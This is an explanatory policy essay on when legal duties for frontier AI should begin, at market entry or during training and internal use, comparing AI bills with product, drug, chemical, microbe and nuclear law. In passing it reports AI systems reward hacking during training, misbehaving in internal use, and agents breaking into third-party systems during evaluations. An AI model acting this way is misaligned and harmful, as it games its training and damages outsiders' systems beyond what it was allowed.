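# When legal duties on frontier AI begin: at market entry or during development

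## What a trigger is and where it can fall in the life of a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies have the money and computing power to train them. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California and New York each enacted a frontier AI law before the end of that year. Every duty these laws place on companies needs a trigger, the event that makes the duty binding. Product law usually uses a market-entry trigger, so duties begin when a company first sells, releases or otherwise supplies a product to others. With a development-stage trigger, duties begin earlier, when a company plans, begins or continues training a model, or when its own staff start using it.

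The choice matters because a model can exist and do things for months before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI law inherited several assumptions from product regulation: that development finishes before deployment begins, that the risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties therefore attach at market entry. The first two concern how companies build and use models, and can now be at least partly checked against the public record.

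### Coverage, trigger and duty

Disputes about "early" and "late" regulation easily confuse three parts of a rule that a legislature can set separately. A status threshold determines which companies or models a law covers. The trigger determines when a given duty falls due. The duty is what the company must then do, such as notify an authority, write a plan, secure the model against theft, test it, or get permission before going further.

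The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) illustrates the parts of a trigger. It covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These are usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations), and a limit set in this unit is called a compute threshold. A "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The law's main duties fall due at quite different times.

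| Whom the duty binds | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | Having that status | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it every year |
| All frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report before or at the same time |
| Large frontier developers | The same deployment | Add summaries of the risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
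| Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| All frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the state within 15 days |

The statute is thus partly training-based and partly release-based. A company can come under it on the first day of a training run but owe no transparency report until it deploys the model. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, but the California Legislature excluded supply whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so sending it to an outside testing laboratory does not trigger the report. The quarterly summaries are due whether or not the company ever sells anything.

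A duty can also be light or heavy regardless of when it begins. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to get permission. A legislature that wants early warning could impose a light duty, such as a notice, at the start of training and delay a heavy one, such as proof of testing, until there is something to test. Someone can therefore object to licensing training runs without objecting to every development-stage trigger.

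*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) draws another distinction between coverage and timing. It is a question of coverage whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that its developer only ever uses in-house, and a question of timing whether the developer of a covered model must assess its risks before release. For example, a law could require months of safety work before a model is sold but not apply to models that are never sold.

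### From planning to release

A frontier model starts as a plan and a computing budget, which set how many chips the company will use, for how long, and on what data. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, that meant the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). At this point the developer knows the project's scale and cost and how its previous models turned out, but it has no model to test. A duty that applies at this stage can therefore cover plans and security, but hardly results.

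Pre-training is the first large run, in which the model usually learns to predict text from an enormous collection of text. The developer saves snapshots, which are copies of the model's parameters at successive points, and can measure each one. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant or agent through further runs. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers usually also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Several versions of a model may exist at the same time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards.

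By this stage the developer has real evidence about the model, but only from training tasks. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would probably have very strong general capabilities. Through monitoring, it also found forms of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designers intended. It could not tell how that would carry over to real use.

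Evaluation is supposed to close this gap, but it can do so late. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that tests from the preceding few days had left the company unable to rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model at that level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Release began two days later, less than four weeks after OpenAI first suspected that the model had this capability.

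The next stage, internal use, usually begins while evaluation continues. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. For the first time, with Mythos Preview, the company held the model back for 24 hours, kept it out of the tools in which it could act on its own, and ran about a dozen quick assessments. The assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and an early version went to staff on February 24, 2026. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, where the company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Anthropic says it did not find this behaviour sooner because its automated tests imitate very long working sessions poorly, rare behaviour takes many sessions to find, and a small group of testers cannot reproduce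 the variety of a whole company's work.

This is a company's account of itself, though an unflattering one. Risk was present before release, as supporters of earlier duties would expect, but the model would have passed a test required before internal use.

In the last two stages, people outside the developer gain access to the model. In a limited release, the developer supplies it to chosen customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The accompanying risk report is dated April 7 (Anthropic, 2026), which puts the limited release about six weeks after first internal use. In a general release, ordinary customers can use the model. Their reports, and those of journalists and independent researchers, add to what the developer knows and give the public its first independent view of the model.

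The length of the period before release varies a good deal. The usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was available inside the company for six months beforehand. Pistillo repeats the figure elsewhere, citing OpenAI's system card, so the two works do not confirm each other independently. The figure also doesn't show how much of that time went to testing and how much to ordinary work. Six weeks with Mythos Preview is shorter, but a model that works through long sessions on networked computers can do more in that time than GPT-4, which mostly answered prompts, could do in six months.

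The stages can overlap. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, staff received several snapshots of the model "throughout late-stage training". Anthropic also changed how it was training Mythos Preview more than once because of incidents during the model's internal use.

Development and use also overlapped across versions of a model at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point, while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, six days before the current version reached its first customers. Axios reported that other models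 also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, so using those models was part of developing Astra.

"The start of training" and "first use" can each refer to more than one event. A trigger that uses either phrase might apply once per model, once per training run or once per snapshot, unless the law specifies which.

### Internal use, testing and research

Internal use is the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it. Much of the literature calls this internal deployment and defines it slightly more broadly. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", so a model counts as soon as staff can access it, even if they don't use it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet operational.

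In a test, people run the model to learn about it, and nobody relies on the output. During the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replayed a week of real coding requests through the model under offline monitoring. This was a test, even though the requests came from real work, because the aim was to see what the model would do with them. If an engineer gave the model the same request in order to use the code, that would be internal use.

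In research on a model, the model is what is being studied, as when scientists examine its internal workings. When a model writes the code for an experiment on its successor, the company is using it as a tool, even though everyone involved would call the activity research. The distinction matters legally because some laws exempt research and development, and Kwon and Casper find the boundary between exempt research and operational use unclear. Some cases will remain mixed. Anthropic, for example, described the early snapshots of Opus 4.6 as serving "provisional internal use and evaluation" at once. When one session serves both purposes, the sensible test is whether the company relies on its output.

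### Four test cases

Four invented models help to compare triggers, since each one puts a different part of a rule under strain.

In the ordinary case, which is close to the reported history of GPT-4, staff use Model A for six months before its sale. A market-entry trigger takes effect when the company sells Model A, so the only dispute is about what can go wrong during those six months.

The company never sells Model B, which spends two years writing code and running experiments for its successors. Pistillo notes that in-house use can be permanent. Stix and colleagues write that a company might prefer this because automating the work of AI researchers could be worth more than selling access, and because competitors can't learn from a model kept in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers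 increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research.

None of that shows that companies are permanently withholding their best models. The clearest published case in Stix and colleagues is TestGen-LLM, a tool that Meta used only internally to help write code for Instagram and Facebook. Astra and Mythos Preview both reached outside customers. Fortune (2026) mentions an unreleased OpenAI model, but the company deactivated it after it took part in a cyberattack, which is a different reason for never reaching the market. For now, Model B is partly a projection from plausible incentives.

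Model C is a variant without refusal training, and during a test it affects an outside company's computers. Developers have good reason to keep such variants because refusals can hide what a model can do, and Anthropic used its own when assessing catastrophic risks. A similar accident occurred in 2026, when, as OpenAI acknowledged, agents running one of its cyber evaluations compromised a third party's systems. The harm falls on an outsider, but no outsider has received the model and no employee is using it for work, so a trigger tied to either market entry or internal use could miss it.

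Model D falls below the compute threshold but matches larger models. Its developer trained it on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation, and lets it use a lot of computation for each answer. The difficulty is the model's legal status, since moving the trigger earlier has no effect on a model the law does not cover. The California Legislature counts the original training run and later modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but its definition does not mention computation at the time of use. The Legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

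## Market entry as the trigger in product law

The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a non-binding handbook, traces the European Union's rules for manufactured goods to directives meant mainly to remove trade barriers between member states. These directives set detailed technical requirements for one type of product at a time, and until 1986 every member state had to agree to them.

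In 1979, in a case about the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon, the Court of Justice held that goods lawfully marketed in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A state could keep them out only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only by proportionate means. The Council of Ministers followed in May 1985 with what became known as the New Approach. Legislation would list the essential requirements that products must meet when companies place them on the market, and voluntary standards would supply the technical detail. A company that meets the requirements gains the right to sell throughout the Union. It doesn't need that right for a machine that never leaves its workshop, so the duties naturally begin at market entry.

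Product liability law applies after a product has caused harm. It makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products but does not require official approval beforehand. Product safety law and liability law support each other. Many EU manufacturers check their own products and declare that they meet the requirements, and the European Commission notes that authorities accept these declarations more readily because liability legislation exists. For riskier or more complex products, the rules can also require an outside body to examine the design.

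### What counts as entering the market

In EU law, a company makes a product available on the market when it supplies the product for distribution, consumption or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Placing on the market is the first such supply. It requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties to transfer ownership, possession or some other right. Hire, loans and gifts all qualify, and the product doesn't have to change hands physically. Manufacture must be finished, so a contract to build a machine next year does not yet place that machine on the market.

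The test applies to each unit. If a new safety rule takes effect in June, a toaster that the maker first sells in July must meet it, even if the design is older. This suits goods sold as separate units better than it suits an AI model, since thousands of customers may use a single copy of a model over a network.

According to the European Commission, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by sending pre-production units away for testing, showing a prototype under controlled conditions at a trade fair, or keeping finished goods in a warehouse. Making a product for one's own use does not count either, unless the law for that type of product covers own use, as the laws on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives do.

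Some EU laws add another trigger, putting into service, which is the first use of a product by its end user for its intended purpose. An employer puts a machine into service when its employees first use it for work, even if nobody has sold the machine. Product law can therefore cover goods that never reach a customer, but only where the legislature has chosen this trigger. The EU AI Act uses both "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

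The boundary is not entirely clear even for ordinary goods. In one example in the revised guide, a manufacturer that supplies a product to its own employees places it on the market. The law firm Cooley (2022) pointed out that this appears to conflict with the exception for own use. A developer that gave its staff a model would have placed it on the market under the example, but not under the older and still official reading.

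### Why product law waits for the sale

Four premises support a market-entry trigger. Legislators seldom state them as an argument, but each explains part of the rules above. All four hold for a toaster. They are harder to apply to a device that a hospital makes for its own patients. The same is true of Model A, which staff use for six months before its sale, and Model B, which the developer never sells.

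One premise is that a product can harm the public only after it is supplied. A faulty toaster on a test bench can burn an engineer, whom workplace law protects, but it can't burn a member of the public until somebody supplies it to one. The hospital's device is an exception, because it can injure patients, who are members of the public, even though the hospital has sold nothing. For medical devices, among other goods, EU law therefore uses putting into service as a trigger alongside placing on the market, and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation has a separate rule for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself.

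Model A can also harm outsiders before its sale if staff connect it to the internet, as the 2026 accident in OpenAI's cyber evaluation showed. Model B affects outsiders partly through the company's later models. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of external deployment, because the models a company uses for research help determine what it later releases. A release rule would still apply to Model B's successors if the company sold them, but it would not cover what Model B did to other people's computers in the meantime, or any flaw that it introduced into a successor and that pre-sale tests did not find.

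Others can also observe a sale and identify the seller. An inspector can buy a toaster, read the manufacturer's name and address on it, and take it apart. A hospital is not a seller, but authorities know where it is and can visit. The release of Model A is similarly public, and Kwon and Casper list what regulators can then learn without the developer's help, from users' reports, independent researchers, the press and rival companies. Regulators have none of this information in the six months before release, and they never get it for Model B. The best reason to keep a market-entry trigger is that market entry is easy to observe, since a duty does little good if nobody can tell when it has begun. But this only makes the duty easier to enforce, and doesn't show that an unsold model is less dangerous.

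Market entry also works as a trigger because the product's design has stopped changing by then, so an inspector who tests one toaster learns about the next ten thousand. Under EU rules, ordinary repairs don't require a fresh assessment, but a major change can make an old product legally new. The European Commission applies this to software too. An update makes a product new if all three conditions are met: it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment; it alters the hazard or raises the risk; and someone then makes the product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service.

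The design of a medical device may never settle if a hospital's own engineers maintain it and can keep adjusting it. Model A becomes more stable around its release, when customers start to build on a particular version and need it to stay compatible. Before then, staff may be working with a succession of snapshots. Model B never has to settle. Kwon and Casper observe that a company can keep training an in-house system on its own data, connect it to other systems, and split it into variants that develop separately. Under a law triggered only by market entry, the EU's rule on modified products would never apply to Model B, because nobody supplies the changed versions to anyone.

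The remaining premise is that research should stay free of regulation. An engineer may build and destroy fifty dangerous toasters without filing a document, and this work leads to safe ones. The same reasoning favors lighter duties for a hospital that improvises a device for a rare condition, because requiring a manufacturer's full paperwork might leave the patient without a device. For Model A, the premise protects the testing in those six months but not the ordinary office work. Model B's experiments on its successors are internal use too, but a company could easily call them research. Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow exemption could burden legitimate research, while a broad one would invite companies to relabel ordinary use as research.

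A legislature could protect freedom of research without a market-entry trigger by explicitly exempting tests and experiments, while still attaching duties to everything else a company does with an unreleased model. Of the four premises, only observability gives a strong reason to wait until a model like B is sold, and that reason would weaken if regulators could learn of the model's existence another way.

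### AI proposals that copy the trigger

American lawmakers have nonetheless kept using release as the trigger. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), for example, is a bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a Department of Energy program to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of human control. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. Use by the developer's own staff does not count, but sending the system to an outside laboratory apparently would, because the bill lacks the exception for evaluation in California's SB 53.

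The bill combines this definition with a duty that begins much earlier. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce must take part in the program, and the definition of a developer includes "taking steps to initiate a training run". On request, the developer must hand over code, training data, model weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and details of how it trained the system. The drafting is a little untidy, because a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, yet a developer can fall under the bill by starting the run that will pass that figure.

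The ban on deployment is narrower, because it requires developers of covered systems to meet the duty to take part but not to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated could still release a model that performed alarmingly. The bill's sponsors wanted the program to give Congress evidence, and they asked the energy secretary to recommend, within 360 days, a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licensing.

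For Model A, the duty to take part could begin with training, and the ban would apply six months after staff started using the model. For Model B, the ban would never apply, and the duty to take part would apply if in-house research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce, which Kwon and Casper consider arguable. They also conclude that purely internal systems face no enforcement mechanism under the bill. That goes too far, because developers can be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part as well as for unlawful deployment. Their point about detection is stronger. The department can demand materials only from developers it knows to be covered, and it has no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company.

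LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A page of the same name from The Lobby News lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, but no vote in either chamber. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

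A House bill from July 2026 shows how a law triggered by release can fail to cover the event that prompted it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, much like the accident with Model C. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before January.

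According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Senate leaders were negotiating a draft that would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers could have challenged a decision to block a model in federal court. The draft also included a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

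These two parts of the draft need not have the same trigger. A power to block a release applies only once a company wants to release something. A duty about design could apply from the first planning meeting, or only to models that companies intend to sell, depending on how the senators defined a product. They had published no text as of mid-September, so it is impossible to tell which they meant. On September 16, critics who wanted the point settled, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations, asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

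By the end of that month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. The election gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Cruz still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

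The White House considered a lighter version of the same idea. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* described early discussions of an executive order that would set up government review of models before their public release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block their commercial release, whereas the Senate draft would have allowed release only if the government did not object. Under both proposals, the planned release determines when a company must submit a model, and a company that plans no release has nothing to submit.

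A White House official called talk of an order "speculation" at the time, and Tom's Hardware noted that the government had no legal authority to require such reviews. In mid-October, AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that federal policy still relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and that Congress had passed no AI law. But AFP also reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

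The wording of the bill that Anthropic circulated in October goes further than the Senate draft. It would allow the government to block a model's release *or use*, which could include use by the developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists strict conditions for doing so. There must be a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that their developers can no longer control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Under the policy framework behind the bill, a developer of very large models can qualify by either earning more than $500 million from AI or spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test matters for Model B, whose developer might have little or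 nothing to sell. The bill was an early private draft when Baker Botts described it in November.

### How a duty at sale reaches back into development

A legal duty triggered by market entry also affects development. The European Commission explains that by the time a manufacturer places a product on the EU market, it must have designed the product to meet the essential requirements, assessed its risks and its conformity, compiled the technical file, and issued the declaration and markings. Manufacturers can't do all of this on the day of sale, so they have to start earlier. For example, a toaster maker that learns only at market entry that the casing gets too hot has to redesign it, so a sensible manufacturer checks the casing at the design stage.

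The same pressure would apply to the developer of Model A. If it must publish test results at release, it has a reason to record how it trained the model, test early snapshots and fix expensive problems before they spread into later versions. The legislature gets some influence over development without having to define a training run or send anyone to watch it. This is an advantage of the market-entry trigger for models intended for customers, and critics can easily overlook it.

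But the rule sets only a deadline, so a developer can let staff use Model A for five months and do most of the required testing in the sixth. The tests may be good enough to protect customers, but they come too late for anyone the model harmed in the second month. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that important findings can arrive near the end even when a company is looking for them.

The pressure to test and document early also depends on whether the developer wants to sell. If this work costs *c*, the developer expects to sell the product with probability *p*, and it would lose *L* if it reached the release date without the work and could not sell, then, leaving aside its other reasons for care, it will do the work early only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The probability *p* is close to one for a toaster but zero for Model B, so the duty gives Model B's developer no reason to act, however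 large the penalty for an unlawful release. Stricter requirements can even be counterproductive, because they raise *c* only for models that companies sell, which gives an undecided developer another reason to keep its model in-house. The public record does not show that any developer has done so for this reason.

Legislators can restore some of the pressure by making the sale of one model depend on how the company treats another. One enforcement option Kwon and Casper mention is for a regulator to restrict a company's external releases until it shows that its internal systems comply. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill arguably does this already. In the U.S. Senate text, the ban on deployment depends on whether the *person* has met the duty to take part in the testing program, not on whether that person has submitted the particular model. A company that withheld Model B from the program could therefore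 lose the right to release Model A. The threat would work on any developer with products to sell, if the government found out about Model B, but not on a company that earned all its money from using its models in-house.

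## Fields where duties begin before anything is sold

An electricity company sells power but not the reactor that produces it, so a duty triggered by the reactor's sale would never bind the company. Nuclear law therefore imposes some duties before anything is sold, as do the rules on drugs, industrial chemicals and genetically modified microbes. These duties apply even if nothing is ever sold.

### Drugs: before the first human trial

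American drug law has a market-entry trigger, because a company needs an approved marketing application before it ships a drug across state lines. But a company can't show that a drug works until people have tried it, and a trial usually means sending the drug to doctors in several states. *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains that the company or doctor responsible files an IND before the first human trial, and that this filing technically exempts the drug from the shipping rule.

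To get the exemption, the company must submit an application with results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, a plan for the trial, and a commitment to obtain participants' informed consent. The trial can't begin for 30 days, which gives the agency time to check that participants will not face unreasonable risk. If the agency is not satisfied, it can put the trial on hold. According to the Cancer Consortium's *FDA Submission FAQ*, the agency does not use the word "approval" when it lets a trial go ahead. The company needs approval later to sell the drug, and for that it must show that the drug is safe and that it works.

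Research before human trials needs no investigational new drug application (IND). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.2 Applicability* exempts drugs intended only for tests in vitro or in laboratory animals, if companies follow the rules on shipping them. It also exempts some trials of drugs already on sale, but not those that significantly increase the risk to participants. The duty begins with human trials because that is when the drug can first hurt people outside the laboratory. The exception for evaluation in California's SB 53 has no comparable conditions.

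### Chemicals: before commercial manufacture

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical for commercial purposes. EPA has applied this rule since July 1979. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* defines commercial purposes to include any amount made for "immediate or eventual commercial advantage". The company must submit the safety data it has and describe other relevant data it knows of, but it doesn't have to run new tests unless a separate rule requires it.

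The notice can be due even for a chemical the company never intends to sell. Manufacturers often make one substance, called an intermediate, only to use it up in making another. The regulations exempt an intermediate that stays inside the equipment where it forms, but not one that the company removes and stores in a tank. Such an intermediate is much like Model B, which its developer uses to build successors and never sells. The regulations give no reason for starting the duty at manufacture, but the safety studies they cover include studies of workplace exposure and environmental effects. A factory can expose its workers to a chemical, or spill it into a river, before selling any of it.

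A company can make a chemical in small quantities solely for research and development without notifying the EPA. It must warn the people working with the chemical about known risks, and a technically qualified person must use it or directly supervise its use. The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* says that a company doesn't have to apply for this exemption but must be able to prove that it qualifies. Using any of the chemical for another commercial purpose ends the exemption, apart from narrow exceptions such as one for leftovers.

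### Modified microbes: before the first use of a laboratory

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified microbes. This includes creating, growing, storing, transporting and destroying them, as long as the user takes specific measures to limit their contact with people and the environment. If the user disposes of microbes without such measures, a 2001 directive on deliberate release into the environment may apply instead. Once modified organisms have consent under the 2001 directive to be placed on the market, the contained-use rules no longer apply to anyone who keeps to the conditions of that consent.

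The user's first duty is to notify the national authority before anyone uses a laboratory for this work. The user must also assess the risk of each activity and assign it to one of four classes.

| Class of activity | What the user must do before starting |
|---|---|
| 1: no or negligible risk | Notify the authority of the premises once, then keep records of each assessment |
| 2: low risk | Notify the authority of the activity; wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
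| 3 and 4: moderate and high risk | Notify the authority and obtain its written consent, which can take 45 or 90 days |

If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must also be in place before work begins. Users must report accidents immediately. The directive exempts some modification techniques and types of microbe that meet listed safety criteria.

The European Union says it starts this early because escaped microbes can reproduce and spread across borders, and because nobody yet fully knows the nature and scale of the risks. Most users never need permission, though. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, published a summary of reports from 26 member states for 2009 to 2014. In those reports, most contained uses were in class 1 or 2, and most were for research.

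### Reactors: before construction and before operation

In the United States, nobody may start building a nuclear reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or possess or use one without a license. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.10 License required; limited work authorization*, construction begins with work that matters to safety, such as driving piles or laying foundations for safety-related structures. Before that, a company can explore, clear, and excavate the site, put up offices, and have components made elsewhere.

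A company that wants to lay foundations before it has a full permit can request a limited work authorization. It must submit a plan for undoing the work, and if the project fails, it has 18 months to carry out that plan. When the NRC later decides on the full permit, it disregards what the company has already spent.

These provisions suggest why the law starts at construction, even though building a plant exposes nobody to radiation. A regulator would find it hard to refuse an operating license after a company has spent heavily on building the plant, and a flawed foundation is much harder to fix once it is built than at the design stage. Once a plant is running, Kwon and Casper note, the NRC keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

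The nuclear industry has long complained about the burden of duties that begin so early. The NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) reports that in 2006 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to allow site work unrelated to safety without prior permission. It argued that companies needed to shorten the time between deciding to seek a license and starting commercial operation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changing the legal definition of "construction" as part of a wider effort to speed up licensing, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. But the requirement to get permission before construction has so far survived, including in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.600 Construction and manufacturing*, part of a new, voluntary licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026.

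### Why these duties start early

In three of the four fields, the activity itself can injure people before a sale. Drug trials can hurt participants, chemical plants can expose workers and neighbors, and microbes can escape from a laboratory. Reactors need a construction permit for a different reason. A reactor is dangerous only when it runs, but by then it may be too late to change the design cheaply or to refuse permission. Waiting is also a problem with microbes, because nobody can recall an organism that has begun to reproduce in the wild the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty product.

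The weight of a duty seems to depend more on the hazard than on how early it falls due. Early duties are often lighter than later ones. A chemical company gives notice, and a drug company waits 30 days for a possible objection, which is far less than it must do to win approval for sale. But permission to build a reactor and written consent for class 3 and 4 work with microbes are both heavy requirements.

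The precedents also support different starting points for an early duty on AI. Under drug law, a chemist can invent a molecule and test it on animals without an IND. Under the closest equivalent for AI, a company could train and test a model freely, and duties would begin when its staff started to use it. Chemical law similarly exempts research batches but not commercial use. The contained-use directive, however, covers the act of modifying a microbe, and nuclear law requires permission before construction, so these two are better precedents for a duty at the start of training.

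### What carries over to AI

The contained-use directive is the most useful of the four for AI, because it covers microbes that nobody will ever sell. A similar AI rule would apply to Model A before its six months of staff use, and to Model B throughout its two years. Under the directive, users must also tell the authority if they change an activity in a way that could significantly affect its risks, and the authority can then suspend the work. An equivalent AI rule would cover later changes to a model used only in-house.

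The contained-use directive also requires a report on any significant unintended release that could be hazardous, whether the work was research or production. An AI rule written this way would cover Model C's accident during testing. It would also cover Model D, which falls below the compute threshold, because the directive sets the class by the risk of the activity, not the size of the laboratory. The drawback is that many small developers would have to assess their models too, unless the legislature exempted types of model it knew to be safe.

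Companies might object that notices would reveal their trade secrets. The European Union lets users ask to keep information confidential, except for the microbes' general characteristics, the location and class of use, the containment measures and the foreseeable effects. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's training methods while requiring it to disclose how it secures the model and what harm it foresees from the model.

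The chemical exemption for research would be harder to copy. It covers research on the chemical itself "or another substance", so an AI version might exempt Model B whenever the company used it to run experiments on its successors. Using Model B to write code for the company's products would end the exemption, but using it to automate AI research might not, and that use worries many supporters of earlier duties. Chemical law also limits the exemption to the quantity reasonably necessary for the research. That limit has no obvious equivalent for a model, since a company can run as many copies as its computers allow.

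### What does not carry over

The four classes of contained use depend on an assessment before work begins. Microbiologists can base it partly on what they know of the original organism, but a developer planning a model larger than any before it has much less evidence. The developer may not suspect a dangerous capability until shortly before release, as happened with Astra. Under European Union rules, users who are unsure which class applies must take the stricter protective measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for weaker ones. Applied to AI, this rule could put almost every frontier training run in the highest class. Frontier developers would then need permits, whereas the system mostly requires only notices from laboratories.

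Drug companies can test a drug for toxicity in animals before giving it to people, and these tests are an established, if imperfect, guide to human safety. Tests of an AI model before internal use are less dependable, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. An AI law could set a trigger at first internal use, as drug law does at first human use, but regulators would have weaker evidence when deciding whether to object.

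Inspectors can also visit reactors and laboratories. A large training run has a physical site too, but once training ends, a company can copy the model to other data centers and let staff use it from anywhere. Keeping the model contained may also make it less useful. Scientists can study a dangerous microbe inside a sealed room, but much of a model's value to a company comes from connecting it to code, data and other computers.

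### Approval from training onward

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, would require official approval before training and again before deployment. It is modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, but it also draws on drug regulation. It opens with a disaster from 1937, when an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them.

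That history strongly supports requiring tests before sale, but it gives less support to duties during development, because the medicine poisoned people only after the company shipped it.

Under the proposal, a developer planning to train a model above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures, and the authorization would specify details of the model, a training timetable, and estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. While the developer trained the model under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed these experiments after training, the developer would receive a deployment card stating how it could use or supply the model and which safety measures it had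 to maintain.

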